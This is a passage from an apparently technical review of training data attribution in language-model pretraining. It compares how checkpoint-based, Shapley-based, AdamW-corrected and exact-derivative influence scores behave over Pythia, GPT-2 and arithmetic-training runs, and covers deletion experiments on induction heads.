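The shares depend on how the researchers handled negative contributions. They rescaled the scores in each interval so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Suppose two groups have average contributions of 1 and 2. If the lowest score in the interval is 0, their shares are 33% and 67%. If a single example scores −8, the rescaled averages are proportional to 9 and 10, and the shares are 47% and 53%. The even split late in training might therefore partly reflect a few examples with very negative scores.

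Harder text also tends to have larger gradients, so a hard text and an easy text would get different scores even if their gradients pointed in the same direction. This may explain part of hard text's advantage, but not why the advantage is largest in the middle of the run.

### From literature to science and code

An automatic classifier assigned each example to one of 26 domains, such as "Finance" or "Food and Drink". To compare subjects, Nishida and colleagues drew 100 examples per domain from each interval, so that common domains would not dominate, and looked at the 130 examples with the highest scores and the 130 with the lowest. If subject made no difference, each domain would supply about five examples to each group of 130.

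In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the shift in topics during training is clearest among the lowest-scoring examples. "Science" and "Computers and Electronics" made up a large share of these in the first half of training. Their shares then fell, and "Books and Literature" became more common. Scientific and technical text did not dominate the highest-scoring examples early on, but its share tended to increase later in training.

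Between steps 4,000 and 5,000, one of the lowest-scoring texts was a web page's table of contents in HTML. In the next interval, one of the highest-scoring texts was a rambling interview. After step 107,000, a passage about computer simulations of materials scored near the top, and a scene from a novel scored near the bottom.

Early in the run, most of the lowest-scoring 5% of examples presumably still moved the model slightly towards its final parameters, since at most about 1% of examples in the random samples were opponents (examples that moved it away) before step 70,000. The low-scoring examples' gradients might have pointed in other directions, as Nishida and colleagues suggest, or been small, for example because the text was repetitive markup that the model had already learned to predict. The domains differ in difficulty and formatting as well as subject, and the study doesn't separate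 the effects of these properties.

The analysis doesn't cover the very start of training either, because the intervals between the first few checkpoints contain fewer than the 2,600 examples it requires.

### How far the pattern holds

The approximation from checkpoints is least accurate early in training. To test it, Nishida and colleagues retrained the 70-million-parameter model over three intervals and saved the parameters at every step:

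| Interval | Correlation with exact contributions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1,000–2,000 | 0.622 | 0.592 |
| Steps 10,000–11,000 | 0.808 | 0.811 |
| Steps 100,000–101,000 | 0.950 | 0.947 |

The agreement improves because the parameters change less between later checkpoints. But the "exact" contributions also assume SGD, though the models were trained with Adam. The test therefore measures the error from using sparse checkpoints, not the error from assuming the wrong optimizer, which Deng and colleagues found to be large for a different trajectory-based score.

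The average contribution peaked in the middle of training at every model size except 160 million parameters, where it was high both early and late. The advantage of hard text appeared in the middle of training for the four larger models, but only towards the end for the two smallest.

The shift from literature to science also depends on model size. In the four models with at least 410 million parameters, scientific and technical text became less common among the lowest-scoring examples in the later stages. In the two smaller models, it became more common there towards the end. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly, so that training ends before the share starts to fall. This is plausible, since the share in the larger models also rose before it fell, and training the small models for longer would test it. Among the highest-scoring examples,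 only the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters showed similar shifts, and no single trend appeared at all six sizes. The changes also tended to be weaker in larger models, so it is unclear how much of the pattern would remain in a model with far more than 12 billion parameters.

Changing the random seed mattered less. All the runs with 410 million parameters, except the one with seed 3, showed the same shift as the main Pythia model of that size. *PolyPythias* had already identified the seed 3 run as an outlier whose loss spiked and whose performance dropped. Excluding it leaves only two ordinary seeds at this size. But these runs trained on the standard Pile and never began a second pass, so a second pass can't be the cause of the shift.

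Nishida and colleagues also varied the initial parameters and the data order separately. The domain patterns were highly consistent across initial parameters and varied somewhat more across data orders. However, these models had only 160 million parameters, and at that size the shift is in the opposite direction from the one in larger models. The results show that the pattern is stable at that size, but they don't show that the shift in larger models would persist if only the data order changed.

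Another kind of evidence also suggests that technical material becomes more important later, at least in large models. Biderman and colleagues compared accuracy on arithmetic and factual questions with how often the relevant terms occur in the training data. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a correlation appeared after step 65,000. For multiplication problems with 16 worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy gap between common and rare terms in the largest model grew from 11.6 percentage points at step 13,000 to 62.4 at the end. In the 160-million-parameter model, it grew only from 0.6 to 3.0. These results show that the frequency of the relevant terms mattered more for the large model's behaviour later in the run, but they don't show when the model was trained on the texts that helped it.

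### Changing the endpoint

The contribution score depends on where the run ends. To measure this dependence, Nishida and colleagues replaced the final parameters of the 1.4-billion-parameter model with those from four earlier checkpoints. They recalculated the scores in five intervals, starting at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000, and compared them with the originals. The table gives averages over the five intervals. Its last column shows what the rank correlation would be if rankings stayed the same before the new endpoint and reversed completely after it.

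| New endpoint | Rank correlation with original scores | Shared examples in the top 5% | Correlation from reversal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 30,000 | −0.554 | 6.4% | −0.6 |
| Step 70,000 | −0.174 | 31.6% | −0.2 |
| Step 120,000 | 0.566 | 68.0% | 0.6 |
| Step 140,000 | 0.997 | 97.2% | 1.0 |

Reversal is expected because, after step 30,000, an update that moves the model towards its state at step 143,000 usually moves it away from its state at step 30,000. Only one of the five intervals comes before step 30,000, so reversal in the other four would give a correlation of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. The measured correlations are all close to these predictions. The negative values are therefore weak evidence that the choice of endpoint matters while the model is still moving towards that endpoint.

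The highest-scoring examples are less stable than the full rankings. When step 30,000 was the endpoint, an average of 6.4% of each interval's top examples matched those under the original scores. Even if all of this overlap came from the interval at step 10,000, that interval would have kept only 32% of its top examples. The comparison of domains uses such extremes, so a different endpoint might change its results even where the full ranking stays mostly the same.

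The result for step 140,000 is reassuring about small changes, but the test is easy because the parameters move little in the last 3,000 steps and all five intervals come earlier. The result doesn't show what would happen if the run continued for another 100,000 steps or ended with a different mixture of data.

### Scores for particular subjects

If scientific text became more useful in general, loss-based scores should show it too. Nishida and colleagues tested this using 1,000 held-out texts from each of four domains: literature, science, computing and hobbies. At each checkpoint, they took TracIn-style dot products between the gradients of the training examples and the average gradient for each domain.

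The results did not consistently show a shift from literature to science. Early in training, examples from the same domain as the target were strongly overrepresented at the top of the ranking, especially when the target was science, but this became less pronounced later. When the target was literature or hobbies, scientific and technical examples were overrepresented at the bottom early on, as in the ranking by distance. But science text helped with science from early in the run, so its low contribution at that stage doesn't mean the model couldn't yet learn from it.

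An experiment with a mathematics target supports the same conclusion. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) measure how much each document lowers a target's loss during training. Their method adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Suppose a step on either document A or its near-copy B would lower the target's loss by 0.10, and a step on both would lower it by 0.16. Whichever document is counted first adds 0.10 and the other adds 0.06, so averaging over the two orders gives each document 0.08.

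Computing every possible combination of documents in a batch would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues use a formula. With positive scores for helpful documents, it is

value of one step ≈ η (g_t · g_d) − (η²/2) g_d · (H_target G)

where G is the sum of the gradients in the batch and H_target is the Hessian of the target's loss. The first term is the one-step dot product. The second reduces a document's credit when other documents in the batch do the same work. On GPT-2, the formula's error in predicting the change in loss from a step was below 4%, although this again assumes SGD. The calculation reuses quantities from ordinary training and only about doubles the training time, so the method can score documents at every step instead of relying on checkpoints.

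Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a version of the Pile without copyrighted material and added up the values of the documents from each source over the first 10,000 steps. For a mathematical text, ArXiv papers received a much larger share of the credit than their share of the data. Pile-CC, a collection of general web pages, helped during the first few steps, but its value quickly became negative and eventually approached zero. They suggest that the model first learns grammar and common knowledge from general text, and that specialised text matters more after that.

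The change from general to specialised text resembles the shift that Nishida and colleagues found, but it happened over far less text. Each GPT-2 step used 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so all 10,000 steps covered about as much text as 78 Pythia steps. This experiment therefore can't confirm a change that takes place over tens of thousands of Pythia steps. It also used only one mathematical target. The shares of the sources soon became stable, partly because they are based on running totals, which a few hundred later steps can hardly change.

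### Is the middle of training the most important part, or the ends?

Nishida and colleagues find the largest contributions in the middle of training, whereas data value embedding gives high scores to documents at the start and end. Scores from In-Run Data Shapley, the method in the GPT-2 experiment, shrink towards zero as training goes on. These results look contradictory, but they answer different questions about different runs:

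| Measure | What a high score means | When scores are highest | Text in the analysis, in Pythia steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to distance | The update moved the parameters far towards their final values | Around step 40,000 | 143,000 |
| Data value embedding | Removing the example would raise the final loss, per unit of learning rate | At the start, with a later rise towards the end | About 1,600 |
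| In-Run Data Shapley | The update lowered the target's loss immediately | At the start | About 78 |

Parameters can move a long way with little effect on the loss. Suppose the loss is 50a² + 0.005b², and training takes the model from a = 1, b = 10 to a = 0, b = 0. If training corrects a first, the loss falls from 50.5 to 0.5, which is 99% of the total improvement, but the squared distance to the endpoint falls only from 101 to 100. Correcting b then accounts for 99% of the squared distance and 1% of the improvement. Likewise, a model that quickly learns the most common patterns in text and then spends a long time on finer adjustments could show the largest effects on loss at the start and the largest movement later.

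The definitions also treat late examples in opposite ways. Near the end of a run, the model has little distance left to cover, so even an update in exactly the right direction makes a small contribution. Data value embedding instead favours late examples, because their effects have had little time to fade. Wang and colleagues also divide its scores by the learning rate. Dividing the contributions in a Pythia run by the learning rate would raise the scores at the end tenfold relative to those at the peak learning rate.

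The training runs differ as much as the measures. In the data value embedding experiment, the period of high scores lasted about 2,000 small steps, which together used as much text as 16 Pythia steps. The whole experiment used far less text than a Pythia model has been trained on by step 40,000. The same amount of text doesn't necessarily produce the same progress, since the experiment's smaller batches gave its model 128 times as many updates per token. Even so, a similar burst at the start of a Pythia run would be hard to see in Nishida and colleagues' curves, which are averages over ten checkpoint intervals. The first ten intervals extend to step 512, so any effect confined to the first 16 steps would be averaged with hundreds of later steps.

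## How far ahead does a score from one checkpoint predict?

At step 20,000 of a Pythia run, the dot product of a document's gradient and a target's gradient estimates how training on the document would change the target's loss one step later. To predict the effect on the finished model, a researcher has to extend that estimate over another 123,000 steps. The horizon, which is the number of steps between training on a document and measuring its effect, is usually very long in pretraining.

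The unrolled formula predicts across many steps by multiplying one factor for each later update. But each factor depends on a batch the model has not yet trained on and on parameters it has not yet reached, so nobody can calculate the product at step 20,000. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, training from the same checkpoint could leave 11% of the document's effect after ten batches with curvature 2 in the relevant direction, or all of it after ten batches with no curvature there.

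After the run, researchers have the later batches and can calculate the product, but the score can still be wrong. The formula may be for a different optimizer from the one that trained the model. It also treats every update as a linear function of the gap between the real and counterfactual runs, and the errors from this accumulate. Finally, the numbers in the calculation can grow too large for a computer to store.

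### A formula for the wrong optimizer

Deng and colleagues sort errors by origin. Config-level errors arise when the formula doesn't match the training procedure, algorithm-level errors come from approximations in the calculation, and system-level errors come from rounding and from processors that don't repeat a calculation exactly. System-level errors were small in their tests. Most config-level errors are easy to avoid because a training log records the batches and learning rates. The main exception is using the SGD formula for models trained with AdamW.

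AdamW's running average of gradients typically keeps 90% of its old value at each step and takes 10% from the new gradient. A document's gradient therefore has a weight of 10% in the step that trains on the document, 9% in the next step and 8.1% in the one after that. About 65% of its total weight has been applied after ten steps, whereas the SGD formula applies all of it in the first.

The corrected formula, AdamW-influence, tracks AdamW's running averages of gradients and squared gradients as well as the parameters, which triples the main computation. Data value embedding compresses gradients with random projections, but AdamW-influence can't, because AdamW scales each parameter separately and a projection mixes parameters together. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the parameters, and for language models they average the scores over ten such subsets.

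The influence formula has to match the optimizer used in training. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the AdamW correction described earlier raised the rank correlation with exact trajectory-specific leave-one-out from 0.432 to 0.825. But when Deng and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the AdamW formula reached a correlation of only 0.047, compared with 0.707 for the SGD formula.

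### Straight-line errors that accumulate

Even with the right optimizer, the formula assumes that the gap between the two runs stays small. Suppose that in one direction x, every later batch has the loss −½x² + ¼x⁴. This curve has a hilltop at x = 0 and valleys at x = 1 and x = −1. The real run sits exactly on the hilltop, where the gradient is zero, and removing a document shifts the counterfactual run to x = 0.01. The curvature at the hilltop is −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the formula multiplies the gap by 1.1 at every step. The actual step adds 0.1(x − x³):

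| Later steps | Gap according to the formula | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 138 | 1.00 |

For 30 steps the formula is almost exact. After that, the counterfactual run settles in the valley while the formula's gap keeps growing.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, proved a limit on how far two such runs can separate when one of them gives some examples a small extra weight ε:

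distance ≤ C ε S (1 + exp(2AS))

Here S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, A limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change, and C limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient. The bound therefore allows the distance to grow exponentially with S. Schioppa and colleagues also found exponential growth in experiments with BERT, a language model, and ResNet, an image classifier, although bounds of this kind are often far larger than the actual distance. After a steeper start, the fitted growth rates ranged from 30 to 130. At a rate of 100, the distance multiplies by about 2.7 each time the learning rates add up to another 0.01, which takes 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth, but they made only one small change to a network, whereas Schioppa and colleagues kept the extra weight on throughout training.

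Schioppa and colleagues then tested how long the scores stay useful. Starting from a checkpoint, they continued training with one of 32 training examples slightly down-weighted and recorded the loss on 16 test examples at every step. All the runs used the same batches in the same order. For BERT, the correlation between the checkpoint's scores and the actual changes in loss was high for a few steps, then quickly fell and fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined steadily. They conclude that researchers should judge influence scores by a limited number of further training steps instead of by full retraining.

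Deng and colleagues found the same two factors, the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, after they had removed the optimizer error. On GPT-2, they compared training sets of 512 and 1,024 text blocks, each block 256 tokens long. Three passes in batches of 32 make 48 and 96 steps. The table gives the rank correlation between AdamW-influence and the exact effects:

| Learning rate | 48 steps | 96 steps |
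|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.810 | 0.785 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.787 | 0.471 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.672 | 0.327 |

Doubling the number of steps barely lowered the correlation at the lowest learning rate but halved it at the highest. The longer runs also contained different text, so the number of steps may not account for the whole difference. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation fell from 0.665 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.276 at 6 × 10⁻⁶. Training lasted only 64 steps, fewer than the 100 planned for learning-rate warmup, so the learning rate never reached those values. For the digit classifier, trained for only 78 steps, the correlation fell from 0.948 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ to 0.043 at 10⁻².

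A higher learning rate makes the score less accurate because longer steps take the two runs further from the point where the linear approximation fits. More remaining steps also make it less accurate, because each one adds an error that later steps carry forward. Within a single run of the digit classifier, the scores ranked images used near the end almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested, but ranked earlier images less well.

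Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the straight-line approximation, but they measure this error as the difference between the true and estimated change in the final parameters. It therefore also includes errors from the Gauss-Newton curvature and from keeping only some of the parameters, so an exact derivative might do better over the same number of steps.

They also derived an estimate of the error that needs no retraining. For one parameter at step k, the new error is roughly proportional to

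η_k [ |gap|² / √v + (H_k gap)² / v ]

where |gap| is the length of the estimated gap, H_k gap stands for this parameter's entry in that product, and v is AdamW's running average of the parameter's squared gradient. The first term reflects changes in the curvature of the loss as the parameters move. The second comes from AdamW's division by √v. Adding these errors over the later steps gives the estimate for a document.

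Both terms contain the square of the gap, so if one document's gap is twice as long as another's, its error will be about four times as large, while its score might be only twice as large. The documents with the strongest effects can therefore have the least reliable scores. In tests on two small networks at two learning rates each, the estimated and actual errors had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 across 4,992 training images. Nobody has yet tested the estimate on a language model, where it would be most useful.

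### Scores too large to store

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested MAGIC, which calculates the exact derivative through the optimizer's updates, over an entire pretraining run. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic, which included problems that multiply and then add. The target was the loss on problems that add and then multiply, such as (45 + 7) × 3. No problems of this kind appeared in training. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of the 200 test problems.

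The run of the smaller model had 30,518 steps. As MAGIC worked backwards through them, the gradient it carried from step to step grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. The usual 32-bit format holds numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Starting from a size of 1, growth of 0.5% per step reaches this limit after n steps, where

1.005ⁿ = 3.4 × 10³⁸

n = ln(3.4 × 10³⁸) / ln(1.005) ≈ 88.7 / 0.00499 ≈ 17,800

At 0.4% growth, it takes about 22,200 steps. The calculation starts at the end of the run, so the documents the model trained on first lose their scores. Growth of 0.5% would leave the first 42% of the run without scores, which is close to the 44.7% of text blocks that actually had no finite score.

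A number format with a larger range would not solve the problem. The largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰. Taken literally, this means that removing one block of 512 tokens would change the target's loss by that amount, although even an untrained model has a loss of only a few units. As in the hilltop example, the formula keeps multiplying a gap that would have stopped growing much earlier. Data value embedding mostly avoids such numbers because its curvature is never negative, but a score of ordinary size can still be inaccurate.

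This difficulty was known before MAGIC. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) explains that derivatives through a training run contain a product of Hessians from every step and can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In one example, the final loss depends smoothly on an optimizer setting when training is short, but the training paths diverge as the number of steps increases. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), instability and overflow are common in methods that differentiate through training.

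Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also tried clipping, which limits the size of the carried gradient during the backward pass and leaves the trained model unchanged. Every block then had a finite score, but the scores predicted retraining poorly, with an LDS of 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each value comes from only 12 retrained subsets, so the true correlation could be zero or moderate, but not near 0.9. If clipping shortens the whole gradient vector at some step, it also shrinks all earlier documents' scores relative to later ones, and the scores no longer sum to the exact derivative.

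Another way to control the calculation is to change the optimizer. AdamW takes the square root of v, and the derivative of a square root is very large near zero. At v = 10⁻¹², it is 500,000, but adding 10⁻⁶ inside the root reduces it to about 500. In a short test, adding this constant improved the scores from unusable to an LDS of 0.96. But over the full run, the constants Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tried either left the scores unstable or, at 10⁻⁴ and above, stopped the model from learning arithmetic.

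### A hundred steps at a time

The same method worked well over short windows. In the four 100-step windows described earlier, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored only the documents used in each window, all of them new to the larger model. They tested the scores against 48 repetitions of each window, each without a random 1% of the blocks:

| Starting step | Test problems solved at the start (of 200) | Median LDS |
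|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 0 | 0.991 |
| 2,114 | 17 | 0.863 |
| 2,718 | 89 | 0.992 |
| 4,530 | 174 | 0.991 |

The scores predicted changes in loss even before the model could solve any problems, because the loss was already falling. They don't directly explain the later jump in accuracy, since the number of solved problems barely changed within a window. All four checkpoints come from the first 5% of a 91,553-step run, so the table provides no evidence about windows late in training.

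On the smaller model, the scores predicted poorly over longer windows. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Overflow can't explain this, because the scores were finite and, at the growth rate from the full run, the carried gradient would have grown only about sevenfold over 400 steps.

Windows with smaller batches also had worse scores. Those with 512 blocks per step had an LDS of 0.97 to 0.99, and one with 64 blocks had 0.08. But with a fixed amount of text, a smaller batch means more steps, and the windows with 512 blocks lasted only 25 steps on this model. One window with 128 blocks per step had a higher LDS (0.854) than one with 256 (0.570) over the same 100 steps. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues therefore don't say whether batch size or the number of steps matters more.

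A score from one checkpoint can remain predictive for more than a few hundred steps. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, exact MAGIC scores for an image classifier had an LDS of 0.91 over all 2,000 steps of SGD training. The LDS fell to 0.78 when retraining left out 5% of the images instead of 1%, as expected from a linear approximation. For a language model with 92 million parameters, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.995 over 256 steps of fine-tuning.

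The summed learning rate explains part of this difference. The fine-tuning run had a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, so its learning rates added up to at most 0.0013. A 100-step window in the arithmetic experiment had a constant rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which adds up to 0.02, and the failed 400-step window reached 0.08. At an average rate of 10⁻⁴, a run of 143,000 steps would reach 14.3. The image classifier can't be compared on this scale because SGD and AdamW use the learning rate differently. A practitioner can't tell from the number of steps alone whether a horizon is safe, so they have to test it by retraining.

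### Scores that use only the checkpoint

MAGIC can't forecast the effect of the next 100 steps, because it needs the batches and updates from those steps. Its success over short windows means that the effect of removing documents is still nearly linear there. Predicting this effect from the starting checkpoint alone is harder.

The plain gradient dot product did badly on the same tests as MAGIC. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows of the smaller model, and 0.21 and 0.13 in two windows of the larger one. A researcher might easily have trusted its rankings without the retraining test, because they looked sensible, with arithmetic near the top and web text near the bottom.

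The accurate predictions of Garima and colleagues covered a single update with SGD, so they don't conflict with this failure. Over 100 steps with AdamW, the dot product leaves out the optimizer's running averages and all the later curvature. Wei and colleagues suggest that dot products lose accuracy faster when the model is further from a minimum, because the parameters then move more. If so, scores from checkpoints in the middle of pretraining should lose accuracy faster than scores from a finished model, which is where their further-training test begins.

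Averaging over data orders helps when the question is about typical further training. Wei and colleagues repeated this further training with 100 data orders, and the averaged results agreed more closely with every type of gradient score as they included more orders. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20. The arithmetic experiment instead tested one fixed data order, and Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues couldn't run SOURCE or TrackStar within their computing budget. Another score from a few checkpoints may therefore do better than the dot product did.

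### Individual rankings belong to one run

Even an accurate score may not apply to another run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored identical blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or the constant inside AdamW's square root. The rank correlations between windows ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Between runs with different seeds, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as random selections would. Scores from short windows had predicted the results of retraining well within the same run, so the disagreement probably comes more from real differences between the runs than from errors in the method.

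Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two sources of error in predicting a new run:

average squared error = (prediction − average effect)² + variance of the effect across runs

Suppose removing a document raises the target's loss by 0.3 in one run, lowers it by 0.2 in another and raises it by 0.05 in a third. The average effect is 0.05, and the variance between runs is about 0.042. Predicting 0.05 for a new run gives an average squared error of 0.042, while predicting 0.3, the exact answer for the first run, gives an average squared error of 0.104. No method can remove the variance between runs, but averaging accurate scores over many seeds brings the prediction closer to the average effect.

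For the arithmetic models, the best correlation across seeds between the scores from two runs is 0.08. At that correlation, the standard formula for averaging noisy measurements implies that each average would need about 46 runs for two independent averages to correlate at 0.8. Lower correlations would require more runs.

Other researchers try to include the randomness of training in the definition of influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) predicts how the distribution of a model's outputs over training runs depends on the data. If removing a document raises the loss by 0.2 in half of the runs and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, the average effect is zero, but the results may become much less predictable. *f-INE* (2025) treats influence as a statistical test that accounts for this randomness. Across three seeds, its scores varied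 64% less, relative to their average size, than those of LESS, a gradient-based method for selecting fine-tuning data.

Rankings of individual examples aren't always this unstable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) examines models for tabular data pretrained on synthetic tasks. Influence rankings of individual tasks had a stability score of 0.85 across seeds and checkpoints. Grouping the tasks by the mechanism that generated them raised the score only to 0.91, and the gains for other methods were similar or smaller. Stable scores can still be wrong, and two methods can each give stable rankings that disagree.

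### Types of text transfer better

Although the scores of individual blocks didn't transfer, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found patterns by type of text that did. Their arithmetic text came in four types: worked examples that show every step, primitive facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", procedures described in ordinary sentences, and code traces. They measured each type's lift, which is its share of the most helpful 5% of blocks divided by its share of all blocks. Worked examples made up an eighth of all blocks, so a lift of 2.64 means they supplied a third of the most helpful ones.

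| Problems solved at the start | Worked examples | Primitive facts | Verbal procedures | Code traces | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 2.13 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.22 |
| 17 | 2.64 | 2.14 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| 89 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 1.15 | 1.51 | 0.21 |
| 174 | 1.44 | 1.63 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Worked examples had the highest lift before the model could solve any problems, and the lift of primitive facts peaked while the skill was forming. Once the model solved most problems, the differences in lift shrank and web text's influence came closer to its share of the data.

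The lifts among the most harmful 5% were nearly the same. The lift measures how sensitive the target is to a type of text, not whether that text helps overall. A worked example is therefore likely to have a strong effect in any run, but it can help in one run and harm in another.

Whether the model has already trained on a text can also affect the lifts. In some fully trained versions of the smaller model, web text became more common among the most helpful blocks and worked examples became less common. The model had already trained on all the arithmetic in those windows, but the web text was new, so Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues don't interpret this as a change in which data the skill depends on.

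To find out how much the model needed each type, they removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, all from one type, and trained for eight passes over the rest, starting from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems. This removed every block of an arithmetic type but only a quarter of the web text. The control removed the same number of random blocks. The table shows averages over three seeds:

| Removed | Problems solved afterwards (of 200) |
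|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| A quarter of the web text | 163 |

Only the results for worked examples, primitive facts and web text differed significantly from the control. The gain from removing some of the web text is hard to interpret, because the deletion raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

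The worked examples' scores averaged close to zero, so adding them up would predict almost no effect from deleting them all. That prediction is wrong, probably because the examples are redundant and thousands of others can make up for a missing one.

Still, ranking the four arithmetic types by lift gave the same order as ranking them by how much deleting each one hurt performance. Two random orders of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching, and the smaller model showed the same order. Lift might therefore help researchers decide which types to test by deletion. However, the evidence comes from a single synthetic task, and the worked examples had the same format as the test.

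### Earlier documents can change later learning

A window's scores cover only the documents used within it, but an earlier document can also matter by changing how fast the model learns from those documents. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues pretrained one small model on web text and another on code, with no arithmetic in either dataset. Neither model solved any of the 200 test problems. After both were trained on the same arithmetic for 800 steps, the model pretrained on code solved 130 of the problems, compared with 26 for the model pretrained on web text.

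Scores for short windows in the arithmetic phase predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly for both models (LDS 0.995 and 0.996). In both cases, worked examples had high lifts, and deleting code traces from the arithmetic phase did no more harm than deleting random blocks. These scores would not reveal the benefit of the earlier code.

The advantage seems to be mainly speed. After further training from a point shortly before each model's main improvement, with some random blocks removed, the web-trained model reached about 130 problems and the code-trained one about 160, averaged over two seeds. The runs were few, but they illustrate why measuring a document's current helpfulness can miss much of its effect on the final model.

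### Working from one checkpoint in the middle of a run

A practitioner with one checkpoint and its optimizer state can estimate which documents would lower the target's loss in the next step, then take that step to check. Predicting further ahead requires the data for the following steps and enough computing power to repeat them. At the main run's batch size, 48 repetitions of a 100-step window amount to 4,800 steps, or about 3% of a Pythia run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues used much larger batches in their windows than in their main run, so the 48 repetitions of one window processed about 42% as much text as the entire run.

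If the scores pass this test, the practitioner can use them to rank the documents in that window for that run. The practitioner can also reasonably expect the target to be sensitive to the same types of text in similar runs, but shouldn't expect the same documents to help. To decide that a type of text is unnecessary, the practitioner needs a deletion experiment.

A single checkpoint isn't enough to measure how much an earlier document still contributes, because its parameters combine the effects of everything the model has trained on so far. Separating out one document's effect requires earlier checkpoints or a second run. A single checkpoint also isn't enough to predict which documents will matter at the end. Even Nishida and colleagues' scores, which use the final parameters, changed greatly when they chose a different endpoint. Someone who controls the rest of the run can avoid forecasting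 that far by predicting only a few steps ahead and then computing new scores for the next documents, as Deng and colleagues do when they select training data.

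## What do insertion and removal experiments show about lasting effects?

The most direct way to measure a document's lasting effect is to change the data, continue training and compare the model with one from an unchanged run. This comparison doesn't depend on an influence formula, although some researchers use one to choose which documents to change. These experiments cover both skills that can be learned from much of the corpus and facts that appear in a single passage. For both, the gap between the two runs usually narrows as training continues, but for opposite reasons.

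### Deleting and duplicating the data behind a skill

A transformer's attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It relies on a simpler head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, which adds to each token information about the token before it.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training sequences that build these heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. To track a head, they repeated a short string of random tokens and measured how strongly the head attended from each token in the repeat to the token it should copy from the original. This induction score is about 0.1 before the head forms and 0.4 to 0.5 afterwards. In the smallest model it rises between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and in the largest within the first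 800 steps.

They scored every sequence in these windows, about a million for the smallest model, using the classical influence function with two changes. They measured influence on how much the head favours the correct token on repeated random text, instead of on a loss, and they included only the head's own parameters. The scores therefore leave out any help a sequence gives through other components. A positive score means the sequence strengthens the head. The highest-scoring sequences were full of repetition, such as XML and LaTeX markup, encoded data and strings like "AczgAczgAczg".

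Chen and colleagues then retrained the models through each window, either ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences, about a tenth of the total, or inserting extra copies of them. Deletion weakened or delayed the heads, and duplication made them form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random sequences had little effect. They also tried adding other sequences that matched the high scorers in repeated word pairs and triples, variety of tokens and subject area. This sped up the heads' formation less than adding the high scorers themselves, so the influence scores captured more than simple repetition.

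Despite these differences in timing, the induction scores eventually levelled off at similar values. This plateau came early in training, because the windows end by step 2,000, little more than 1% of a Pythia run. A single head's score can also be a poor measure of the whole skill. In the 160-million-parameter model, the interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, which suggests that one head can partly replace another.

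### Why an effect can disappear by the end

Chen and colleagues ran two more tests of whether the heads depended on particular sequences. They replaced the high-scoring sequences in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring ones from earlier or later in the window. Replacements from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 and 1,900–2,000 all worked better than random ones. They also found that high-scoring sequences occurred evenly throughout the window, so a sudden increase in helpful text didn't cause the sudden rise in the induction score.

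The second test ignored the gradients from a random 95% of the sequences, and the induction score still rose noticeably. This left about 51 sequences in a batch of 1,024, with roughly the same mixture of text. The optimizer, Adam, also adjusts for the overall size of the gradient, so the model can still take steps of a reasonable length. The result shows that most of the data in the window is redundant for this skill, but not that induction heads would form without any repetitive text, because the remaining 5% still contained plenty of it.

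The helpful text can also be synthetic. Chen and colleagues used a large language model to extract templates from 2,000 high-scoring sequences and write programs that filled the templates with new content. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the window from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest.

When other data can teach the same skill, removing documents mainly changes when the model learns it. Suppose a head's score follows an S-shaped curve and reaches half its final value of 0.5 at step 1,500, and removing some documents delays the whole curve by 100 steps:

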